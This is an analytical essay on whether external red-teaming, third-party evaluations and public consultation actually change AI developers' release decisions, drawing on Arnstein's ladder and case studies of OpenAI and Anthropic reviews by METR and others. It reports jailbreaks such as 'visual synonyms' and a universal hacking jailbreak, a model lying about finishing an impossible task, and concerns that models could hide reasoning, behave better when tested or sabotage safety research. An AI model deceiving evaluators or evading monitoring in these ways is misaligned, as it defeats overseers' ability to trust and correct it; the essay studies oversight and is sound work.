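# Whether external red-teaming and public consultation change AI developers' decisions

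## What makes outside input tokenistic or meaningful

Companies that develop large AI models often seek outside input by paying specialists to attack a model before its release, letting research organisations measure what it can do, appointing advisory councils, and asking members of the public how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several reasons for outside assessments: they check the company's safety claims, protect against blind spots and foster trust in its safeguards. An assessment can foster trust even if it never had a chance of changing anything, as long as nobody knows that.

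Outside input is *tokenistic* when a developer collects and displays it but it has no realistic chance of changing the decision. It is *meaningful* when it reaches the decision-maker in time, requires a response, and can change the decision even to the developer's disadvantage. The two look much alike from outside, since both can produce a list of testers and a paragraph of thanks.

### The forms of outside input

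In *external red teaming*, a developer invites outsiders to try to make its model or safeguards fail. A red-teamer might spend days looking for a wording that gets the model to give instructions it should withhold. In a *third-party evaluation*, an outside organisation uses its own methods to measure a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 on long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

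Sometimes outsiders review the developer's methods instead of running tests themselves. OpenAI arranged this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download. To test whether a malicious user could retrain the model to do serious harm in biology or hacking, OpenAI retrained it as such an attacker might. It then spent several weeks sharing results with outside assessors and collecting their recommendations. Few organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated the experiment, so it was more useful for the assessors to check OpenAI's version.

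Subject experts probe models in a less structured way. OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful, and asked them to test it on biological scenarios they devised. They scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, because the experts were judging what the model could do.

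The remaining forms involve less direct contact with the AI system. An *advisory board*, such as OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, gives advice over a long period, usually on a broad subject. In a *public consultation*, a developer or government asks members of the public or affected groups for their views before a decision.

The timing of each form of outside input on the path to release matters a good deal. During training, the developer chooses the rules of behaviour it wants the model to follow. Public consultation has its best chance of influencing those rules at this stage, because changing them later may mean training the model again. Advisory boards can also contribute during training, though OpenAI does not tie its own councils to any stage of a release. Next, employees begin to use the model inside the company. The developer alone decides when this happens, and OpenAI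 mentions no outside test as a condition. *Embedded evaluation*, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal material, seems best placed to reach this stage.

Most outside work happens in the tests before release, which involve third-party evaluators, expert panels and red teams. Some of them get early checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model). Evaluators choose their own methods, but the developer chooses the evaluators and sets their access. The developer has more control over red teaming. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) pointed out that a company's own predictions about harm shape who joins the red team and which scenarios they try.

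The next step is the *release decision*, the choice to deploy, delay, restrict or withhold the model. OpenAI writes that outside assessments help inform its deployment decisions, but it doesn't say who makes them. It summarises outside findings in the *system card*, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. In OpenAI's account, no outsider has a vote at any stage.

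### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale for grading participation comes from American city planning. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes eight rungs, ordered by how much power residents had over the outcome. The paper draws on urban renewal, anti-poverty work and Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. Sherry Arnstein had been the programme's chief adviser on citizen participation.

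1. **Manipulation.** Officials put residents on committees to win their support. Urban renewal had committees on minority groups that worked mostly as letterheads, which officials brought out when a plan needed backing.
2. **Therapy.** Officials treat the participants as the thing that needs fixing. A father in Pennsylvania complained to a local agency after a hospital doctor sent his sick baby home and the baby died that afternoon. The agency's board invited him to child-care classes.
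3. **Informing.** Information flows one way, often late. In Providence, Rhode Island, black residents noticed that four of six small playgrounds would go to the white half of a neighbourhood. An official replied with a technical speech about costs per square foot, and the residents endorsed the plan.
4. **Consultation.** Officials ask for opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings. In New Haven, Connecticut, they asked 300 residents for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, in a proposal that residents had had no part in writing.
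5. **Placation.** A few residents get seats or an advisory role, and officials keep the right to judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible.
6. **Partnership.** Residents and officials negotiate and share decisions. In Philadelphia the residents' organisation won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and over $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own staff. No plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and both sides had settled their differences.
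7. **Delegated power.** Residents hold the dominant say over a programme. A neighbourhood corporation in New Haven later had eleven of twenty-one board seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant.
8. **Citizen control.** Residents run the programme and its policy themselves. No Model City reached this rung, because city councils kept final approval.

Arnstein called manipulation and therapy nonparticipation. Informing, consultation and placation were "tokenism", and only the rungs from partnership upwards counted as citizen power.

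Arnstein thought asking for opinions could be a legitimate step, but she classed consultation by itself as tokenism because it gives no assurance that anyone will take the answers into account, while officials can still prove that they asked. She also distrusted the answers. In survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted playgrounds for small children, but most of them had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein suggested that playgrounds might not have ranked so high if the women had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible.

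But consultation did sometimes work, as in one of her own cases. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents agreed to drop the education programme and create credit institutions instead, though nobody had given the residents any power. The rung indicates what participants can count on, but a group with no guarantee may still change a plan if it knows something the planners don't and they listen.

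Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification. She wrote that the real world might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. She also observed that those in power seldom shared it voluntarily. About fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate.

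On this scale, most of what AI developers do with outsiders is tokenism. Red-teamers and consulted citizens are on the fourth rung, and an advisory council whose advice the company can reject is on the fifth.

### Evidence and preferences

That verdict doesn't fit a red team well, because developers don't invite virologists to probe a model in order to give them their fair share of control over it. Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, made a similar objection about health services, where patients, doctors and managers know different things. They argued that Arnstein's sole emphasis on power leaves out these forms of knowledge, and that for some users taking part may itself be the goal.

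In *A Literature Review of Arnstein’s Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Varwell (2022) examined 69 works across planning, housing, health and education and repeatedly found the complaint about power. Some writers doubt that the top of the ladder is always best. One British housing toolkit recommended the fourth of its own eight rungs, where tenants have a real opportunity to influence decisions, over the two above it. Varwell still defends Arnstein's ladder as a starting point for discussion. He notes that Tritter and McCallum proposed replacing it with a "mosaic" of linked ladders but did not illustrate the mosaic or provide a method for using it.

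In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists of science Collins and Evans describe two problems with technical decisions that affect the public. The problem of legitimacy arises when certified experts decide behind closed doors and the public objects. Widening participation helps with that, but it creates the problem of extension, which is how far to widen it. Collins and Evans answer by separating expertise from political rights. Small groups of people without degrees have real specialist knowledge from experience, and they belong in the technical discussion as experts. The general public's claim to a say is political, because having a stake in the result does not give people expertise.

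Red-teamers give AI developers evidence, while consulted citizens give them preferences, so the influence of each needs a different test. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) likewise lists several motives for participation, including redistributing power and learning from people's expertise or preferences.

When outside input is evidence, whether it is meaningful depends on whether the developer checked the finding and, if it held up, changed its risk estimate or safeguards as a result. A developer that shows a finding is wrong is right to ignore it. According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A discovered flaw should therefore affect a release decision much more than a clean result, which may properly change nothing.

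A preference cannot be wrong in that way, so a developer can only follow it, outweigh it with something else, or ignore it. The consultation had no influence if the developer would have written the same rule had the public said the opposite. It also matters who took part, since a preference counts partly because of whose it is, whereas a working attack on a safeguard counts no matter who found it.

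Whether input is tokenistic or meaningful depends on the contribution, and one person can make both kinds. The Denver residents were consulted as citizens, and information they gave about shops changed the plan.

### Four conditions

The test of meaningful input in the following chapters has four parts: timing, access, a duty to answer, and the ability to change a costly decision. English law on public consultation is a useful parallel, although it governs public bodies, not companies. In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023), Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing restated four requirements from *Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures. An authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the results into account.

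*Timing* means that the input arrives while the decision is still open. Most of the parents in *Gunning* received the consultation document on 4 or 5 June, and replies were due by 15 June. The authority adopted its proposals on 12 July. An evaluator who gets a model shortly before a fixed launch date is in a similar position. Early access is not enough if the developer later trains and releases a substantially different model.

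*Access* means that outsiders see enough to say something useful. For an evaluator, this may include a model without its safeguards, or its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI says it gave each of these to some testers. Contracts settle what testers may see and later publish. For a citizen, access means knowing the options, and the surveys of mothers went wrong because the mothers did not know theirs. In a 2014 English case on council tax, the Supreme Court held that a council should have told residents briefly about the alternatives it had rejected.

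*A duty to answer* means that the decision-maker must say what it did with the input and why. This is stricter than the English rule, which requires an authority to consider submissions conscientiously but not to publicise every one. The gpt-oss review comes close to meeting this duty, because OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. But OpenAI did this voluntarily, so it could stop when the questions become awkward.

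*The ability to change a costly decision* has no clear counterpart in the *Gunning* requirements, and it is probably the hardest condition to meet. Developers can accept clearer wording or one more test at little expense. Delaying a launch or withdrawing a feature loses them revenue and perhaps a lead over competitors. The gpt-oss recommendations dealt with how to estimate worst-case risk, and OpenAI changed its retraining process in response. Better estimates may well lead to better decisions, but changing a method is a much smaller concession than holding back a model on outside advice.

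A High Court judge quashed the government's National Disability Strategy because he regarded the survey of disabled people that preceded it as a defective consultation. The Court of Appeal reversed him, holding that the *Gunning* requirements did not apply to the survey. An institution can therefore survey many people without taking on any duty to weigh their views properly.

### Adoption rate and counterfactual influence

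The *adoption rate* is the share of outsiders' recommendations that the decision-maker carries out, even if it would have done so anyway. It is easy to calculate, and researchers have done so for governments and expert reviews. *Counterfactual influence* is the difference between what the decision-maker decided and what it would have decided without the input.

Here is an invented example. A red team gives a developer 20 recommendations before a release. The developer adopts 14 of them, an adoption rate of 70%. But its engineers had already planned 11 of those 14, so only 3 changed anything, and 3 out of 20 is 15%. In symbols, with $N$ recommendations, $A$ adopted, and $P$ of the adopted ones already on the way:

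$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{A}{N} = \frac{14}{20}, \qquad \text{share that changed something} = \frac{A-P}{N} = \frac{3}{20}$$

Five of the 6 recommendations the developer refused would have delayed the release. If none of the 14 it adopted would have done so, the developer followed 70% of the recommendations overall but none that required a delay. The 70% figure doesn't show how the developer handled these cases, which matter most for the fourth condition.

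The second fraction is better than the first but still flawed. The developer usually supplies $P$, and can easily believe it had already planned to do what a good suggestion recommends. Only a dated plan from before the red team reported would settle this. Even a planned fix might have missed the release without an outside recommendation. The fraction can also understate influence because engineers who know that a red team is coming may fix weak points in advance. The red team deserves credit for those changes, but they never appear among its recommendations. Low counts and high adoption rates are therefore both weak evidence of how much difference outsiders made.

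### Participation-washing, security theater and the right to refuse

Critics have accused the AI field of wanting the appearance of outside input more than the substance. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns against "participation-washing" and describes three practices that are called participation. In the first, people do unpaid or unacknowledged work for AI systems, such as when they label pictures to prove to a website that they are human. In the second, designers consult people in short projects. In the third, which is rarer, designers and communities form long partnerships for mutual benefit, which the paper calls participation as justice.

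The paper describes several ways consultation can become tokenistic. Companies may avoid lasting relationships because of cost or concern for intellectual property. Experts often do not know how to run a good process or whom to invite. When cities began to require participation workshops before approving building projects, the workshops could end up being held for show, with experts ignoring what people told them. If that holds for AI, a legal duty to consult could increase the number of consultations without increasing their influence. The paper argues from examples in other fields and does not measure how often any of this happens in AI companies.

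Input can also improve a product while giving participants very little. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how large American corporations adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s to make better products at lower cost. Consumers got some benefit, but the process was very unlikely to empower the participants. On the definitions used here, some of that input was still meaningful, provided it could change costly design decisions. Sloane and colleagues would require more, because their standard also considers who gains.

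A harsher charge than tokenism is that red teaming is "security theater". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises on early systems such as GPT-4 and the first versions of Anthropic's Claude, and found no agreement on what red teaming was for, who should do it or what to report afterwards. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. Crowdsourced testers with limited time tended to stick to risks where attacks were easy, so harder ones may have gone untested.

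Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", but they also said that companies may use it effectively in private. People often quote the accusation without its qualifications. Feffer and colleagues worked from public reports, so they could not see what developers had fixed privately, and the exercises they studied are now several model generations old. Their list of questions for organisers is less dated, and includes who is in charge of carrying out the fixes and what makes that person accountable.

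Developers have a serious reply to both charges. The company that releases a model is responsible for the consequences, and it cannot pass that responsibility to a red team that saw one part of the system for a few weeks. Outsiders also contradict one another, some of their findings are mistaken, and some of the real risks they identify are small enough to accept. A developer that followed every recommendation would be leaving its decisions to people who are not accountable for the results, so rejecting a recommendation is not in itself a sign of tokenism.

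There seems to be good reason not to give every adviser a veto, but that does much less to excuse silence, because a developer can keep the final decision and still explain it. *The politics and policy of the Third Wave* (Collins, Weinel and Evans, 2010) recommends asking and answering as many technical questions as is reasonable, as openly as possible, before making what is always a political choice. A developer following this advice would publish a red team's confirmed finding and say that it considers the risk acceptable before releasing the model. Others could then dispute that judgement with the facts in hand. If confidentiality terms hide the finding, or the developer starts to doubt it only after working out the cost of a delay, outsiders can't tell whether the developer had good reasons for refusing to act or refused because acting was inconvenient.

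## What developers publish about the use of outside findings

Developers write about outside testing in methods papers, in system cards and, since 2025, alongside a few reviews that outsiders publish under their own names. Most of these documents list who tested a model and what they found. Far fewer describe a change the company made because of a finding, and without that information readers cannot tell whether the testing affected the company's decisions.

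### From a finding to a safeguard

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how findings should lead to changes at OpenAI.

OpenAI staff decide what to test by looking at early results, areas where they expect the model to have improved and past problems with harmful content. They turn these into questions about who might cause harm, to whom and how, then recruit testers suited to those questions. For GPT-4, they prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they focused more on misleading pictures and bias. The company usually writes the first list of what to test, and red-teamers can add to it once they start.

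Staff also choose which version of the model to hand over. Testing an early copy without safeguards can expose basic dangers while there is still time to retrain, but these findings are the easiest to dismiss as out of date because the model may change so much before launch that they no longer apply. Testing the released product shows how it behaves for users, but by then they already have it.

OpenAI then gives the testers instructions and access to the model. It sometimes lets them explore freely and sometimes gives them particular threats to try. The testers record each prompt, the model's answer, the type of harm, and how serious they think it is and why. OpenAI usually asks for a fixed format, which makes it easier to add good attacks to its existing tests.

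In the next step, which is probably the most important, staff sort the examples by whether an existing OpenAI policy covers them and, if so, whether the model's answer breaks it. Where no policy applies, staff decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, but they describe no way for a tester to contest the result. Staff can therefore set a finding aside without anyone showing that it was wrong.

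Findings that developers act on can become automated tests. Red-teamers working on DALL-E 3 found gaps involving misleading images, self-harm and sexually explicit content. OpenAI used some of their prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write many similar ones. A second program based on GPT-4 then checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it safely before making an image. Developers can rerun a test like this on later models with little extra work and without the original red-teamers.

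Other findings led to safeguards. Red-teamers used "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, to get sexual images from an earlier DALL-E system, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before deploying the system. They also found that GPT-4o, a model that can talk, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI used their data to build a check that the model's voice stays close to the approved ones. The finding that GPT-4 could encode and decode text led instead to more research into that ability.

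The visual-synonym case is good evidence of influence, because Ahmad and colleagues report both the finding and the change OpenAI made before launch. But they were describing OpenAI's own programme and chose the examples. They don't say how many findings the company received, how many it rejected or whether the findings delayed any launch. They do say that red teaming needs to be paired with thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Without these, the company decides both what counts as a failure and what to do about it.

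### What recent system cards credit to outsiders

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, describes how expert red-teamers attacked the safeguards against biological misuse. With sustained effort, they got the model to produce answers it should have refused. A separate classifier, which screens conversations for danger, identified the most important of these *jailbreaks* (attacks that get round a model's refusals). OpenAI used the findings to "validate safeguard coverage before launch", and reports that the final safeguards blocked the severe attacks it had verified.

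OpenAI's account does not establish that the experts' findings led to a fix, though it reads that way. The classifier may already have caught the attacks, in which case the tests changed nothing but confirmed that the design worked, which is still useful to know before a launch. Or OpenAI may have adjusted the safeguards between the tests and the final version.

Two outside groups tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability. Irregular, a security company, found that it solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, against 5 for GPT-5.4. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and GPT-5.4 had never completed it. OpenAI added protections against large-scale automated searches for software flaws and wrote that capability testing had informed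 their design.

But OpenAI's own tests showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 solved 73% of the scenarios in the company's internal attack simulations, and GPT-5.5 solved 93%. OpenAI would probably have tightened its safeguards without hearing from either outsider. If so, the outsiders' findings were right but had little effect on its decision.

OpenAI also published an unfavourable result. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work ends with Apollo's overall judgement that there was no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than with the earlier models. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 29% figure, but the summary mentions no change made in response.

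UK AISI also tested the hacking safeguards. Its red-teamers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Few other kinds of outside finding are so easy to follow up, because the developer has a specific flaw to fix and the same testers can repeat the attack to check whether the fix works.

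By September the wording had become more general. In the overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cites a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" as evidence that Astra resists attacks better than its predecessor. It also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds against the new model, as Ahmad and colleagues recommended. The overview doesn't separate what outsiders found from what employees found. In a related post on preparing Astra for release, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for the previous model, and attributes the improvement to new training techniques. Outside attacks may have contributed to some of those techniques, but readers can't tell how much from these figures.

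OpenAI explains much more plainly in the same card why it introduced strict controls on training and testing. It writes that the controls followed the Hugging Face incident, in which its own agents had attacked another company, and that they addressed weaknesses the incident had exposed. The overview has no equally direct sentence about an outside tester.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its model remained well below its human engineers at AI research, and cited outside testing as support. It said that testing by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, "was consistent with this conclusion". Readers who see only agreement cannot tell whether outside testers usually agree with the company or whether it mentions them mainly when they do.

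System cards in general have the same problem, because the developer writes them and has little reason to record a finding that it received and ignored. The outsider who made the finding could publish it, but often needs the developer's approval. If a card mentions no rejected findings, that is therefore poor evidence that there were none.

### Public contests

Open events have more testers, but their findings usually have an even weaker link to developers' decisions. At the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several leading companies. Two years later OpenAI offered prizes to anyone who found new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two models whose weights it had just released.

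The number of entrants or successful attacks at such an event measures participation. To show influence, a company would have to link a particular attack to a later fix, ideally with dates and a second test. Even a quick fix had limits for gpt-oss, because OpenAI acknowledged at launch that it could not add safeguards to weights people had already downloaded or take those weights back. The contest came too late to affect the decision to release gpt-oss, but it could help with the next model or help other developers protect their own copies.

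### The gpt-oss review

Before that release, OpenAI had asked a much smaller group to review its experiment testing whether an attacker could retrain the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's safety policy. The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read a draft paper and details of the training data, and METR also received transcripts from tests of an older model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. OpenAI gave the reviewers an hour to question the researchers who wrote the paper.

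Both sides later published their accounts, so this is one of the best available records of a developer answering outsiders point by point.

Much of METR's advice concerned a single test, ProtocolQA, in which a model reads about a laboratory procedure that went wrong because of a mistake and must say how to fix it. OpenAI's model o3, which was close to the High level, had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, so a model's classification might depend on that test. If the retrained gpt-oss did badly on it only because its training had included nothing similar, OpenAI would underestimate what a real attacker could achieve.

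METR (2025) asked OpenAI to train the model on more closely related material, and OpenAI added a set of biology procedures with deliberate errors. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI also updated an old virology test, separated refusals from cases where the model lacked the ability, and added a new troubleshooting test that the model could not have seen in training. The retrained model still scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached the High level in biology or hacking, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

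OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and acted on 11. It acted on 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent (75%) and 2 of the other 10 (20%). This is roughly what one would hope for if reviewers label urgency sensibly and time is short.

METR made 17 recommendations and kept its own tally of what OpenAI had implemented:

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented by OpenAI |
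|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

The figures don't fully match. METR wrote that OpenAI had reported adopting 9 of its 17 recommendations, one more than the table shows. The extra one may be an urgent request that METR considered only partly met. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only 5, yet 6 urgent recommendations remain besides the 6 from METR. Perhaps several reviewers made the same recommendation and rated its urgency differently. Even in a case this well documented, the adoption rate depends on how partly met and duplicate recommendations are counted.

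OpenAI published reasons for rejecting three recommendations, all of them urgent:

- One reviewer wanted it to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI said it had done some of this elsewhere and expected little more from a full rerun.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it covers real laboratory trouble imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a safety signal that nothing else did, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
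- The last would have combined answers from closed models with those from open ones, to see whether an open model could help where a closed one refuses. OpenAI said that closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

These are proper answers, and the second looks right, since removing the one test that strong models still failed would have left a gap. But they cover only 3 of the 11 recommendations OpenAI turned down. Although METR says OpenAI gave the reviewers its reasons for not adopting recommendations, the public cannot judge those for the other eight.

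The most important disagreement was about thresholds. METR asked OpenAI to publish and justify clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it uses a holistic process that includes test results, threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had registered them. Outsiders helped improve the measurement but did not learn what score would have stopped the release.

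OpenAI did not invite the reviewers to discuss the release itself. Its guidelines allowed recommendations about drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, if they concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and a recommendation to wait six months would have been out of scope. OpenAI later wrote that the reviewers had highlighted "decision-relevant gaps", which it then addressed. That seems fair with regard to the evidence for the decision. However, the recommendations, half of which OpenAI adopted, could not include the most demanding kind of advice, such as delaying the release.

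It is also unclear how much OpenAI would have done anyway. The new troubleshooting test appears to be TroubleshootingBench, which has three questions on each of 52 procedures that scientists wrote up from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed the questions, and another 12 took the test to provide a human baseline. That is a lot to finish in 14 business days, so OpenAI may well have started before anyone recommended the test. If so, the test still counts towards the adoption rate, but it is much weaker evidence that the recommendation changed what OpenAI did.

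The draft paper is the best available evidence for measuring outside influence, because it can be compared with the published version. METR had included one such comparison, about thresholds, in its account. OpenAI asked METR to remove it because OpenAI treats the contents of drafts as confidential, and METR, which had signed a non-disclosure agreement, did so. METR says the edit didn't change its conclusions.

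### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic gave METR a broader task in August 2025. Anthropic had drafted a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It showed METR the full text, a version with the confidential passages removed, and an internal team's draft review, and asked METR to comment publicly on both the argument and the removals.

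METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an unusually clear case of an outsider changing a developer's belief. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's chain of thought. Developers can monitor this written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, it may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

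This is about as close to counterfactual influence as published documents can show. Anthropic gave an answer, METR questioned it, and Anthropic rechecked and changed it. Anthropic might later have found the mistake without help, but it had already given the wrong answer to the people whose job was to check it.

METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise confidential information about how much computing power had gone into Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. In response, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, and added some details on how the models differed.

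An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The drop from 23 to 12 shows that the report changed considerably during the review. It doesn't exactly measure how much of METR's feedback Anthropic adopted, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had also dealt with points that METR raised in conversation.

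The three significant issues that remained were all about how Anthropic could know what it claimed:

- Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that a model might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing anything down, especially after training that discouraged it from doing so.
- METR believed that Anthropic had overstated how far it could trust its tests of the model's intentions. The model might recognise that it was being tested and behave better, again without writing this down.
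- For some forms of sabotage, such as corrupting safety research or the training data of later models, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty. METR pointed out that current models might manage them if the company took no precautions.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, mostly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with both METR's review and the internal review, though its team did not endorse every concern. The company thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

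METR assessed the removals from the public version by asking how much Anthropic had taken out, whether its stated reasons held up, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any removal affected METR's disagreements. Anthropic had marked each removal. The missing passages were fairly small and covered matters such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. METR found the removals justified on balance because the details could have helped competitors or people planning misuse. Only the information about computing power and the differences between models was material to METR's assessment, and METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold it.

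Readers who cannot see the missing text learn a good deal from this, but METR's own access was limited. It could not directly verify the estimates of computing power. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their answers matched. By the time it published, it had managed to interview only one, who gave it no cause for concern.

The review also could not have affected the launch of either model, because both were already in use. The next review, of Claude Opus 4.6, also came after the model's launch. Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on the model on 11 February 2026, received a draft review on 25 February and returned a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) then removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not stated in testable terms which abilities a model would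 need to commit sabotage.

In its summary of that work, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A conclusion that relies partly on evidence from after the release cannot have informed the decision to release the model, though it is reasonable to use that evidence once it exists.

Some of METR's recommendations from this review would require Anthropic to do more than change its wording. Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of its internal use of Claude Code, its programming assistant, and METR advised it to move closer to 100%. METR also wanted a stricter way of ruling out dangerous abilities than asking 16 employees for their opinions.

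That survey led to a further dispute. Anthropic had used it as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, and therefore could not automate AI research. The company wrote in its February 2026 risk report that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold, but five of the 16 had at first given answers suggesting that it might. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

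METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that even this was inaccurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the most cautious answer available was "<50% chance", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds, and that employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a more dangerous level. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this and relied partly on its own tests instead.

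METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount, so it wrote a second version of its review with one fewer significant issue and one fewer minor issue. METR (2026) published both versions in May and advised readers to use the original. It had done the same with the review of the sabotage report. Publishing both versions is useful because anyone can compare them and see which criticisms were removed after the developer had read them. OpenAI's rule about drafts prevented such a comparison for gpt-oss.

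Anthropic could have vetoed either of the 2026 reviews but did not. It agreed that METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove confidential details but not block a review.

The miscounted answer was easy to correct. METR recommends more demanding changes for the next survey: a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%. With that option, employees who express a real worry would no longer be counted as a no. If Anthropic adopts the advice, anyone will be able to trace the change to METR's dated recommendation.

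## Contract terms: access, time, payment and the right to publish

METR removed its comparison of OpenAI's drafts from the gpt-oss review because it had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have blocked either of METR's 2026 reviews. Contracts set both restrictions before METR had any findings. Developers rarely publish these contracts, but in November 2025 OpenAI included excerpts from some of its own with its post on external testing.

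### What OpenAI's testers agree to

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they probably come from at least two agreements, since some of the rules differ. They define confidential information broadly, to include anything a tester learns about OpenAI's business, technology or research, everything the tester produces for OpenAI, and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt adds OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and any work a tester did with them. Testers may still talk about information that was already public, that they already had, or that they got from someone who was free to share it.

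Testers may publish research based on their work if it is not commercial, reveals nothing confidential without permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such a review. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds, and it sets no deadline for an answer. A tester with an unwelcome finding might have to wait until interest in the model has faded, and outsiders wouldn't know that a report was awaiting approval.

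The definition of a non-public model matters most for release decisions. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date the tester wants to publish. Suppose a tester discovers, two weeks before a launch, that a model gives good advice on a dangerous laboratory procedure. The tester can tell OpenAI, but generally needs written permission to tell anyone else before the launch, and by then OpenAI has made its decision. Another excerpt allows researchers to publish noncommercial results from the version the public can use. This exception doesn't cover an early checkpoint that was never released, even if the tester found the worst problem there.

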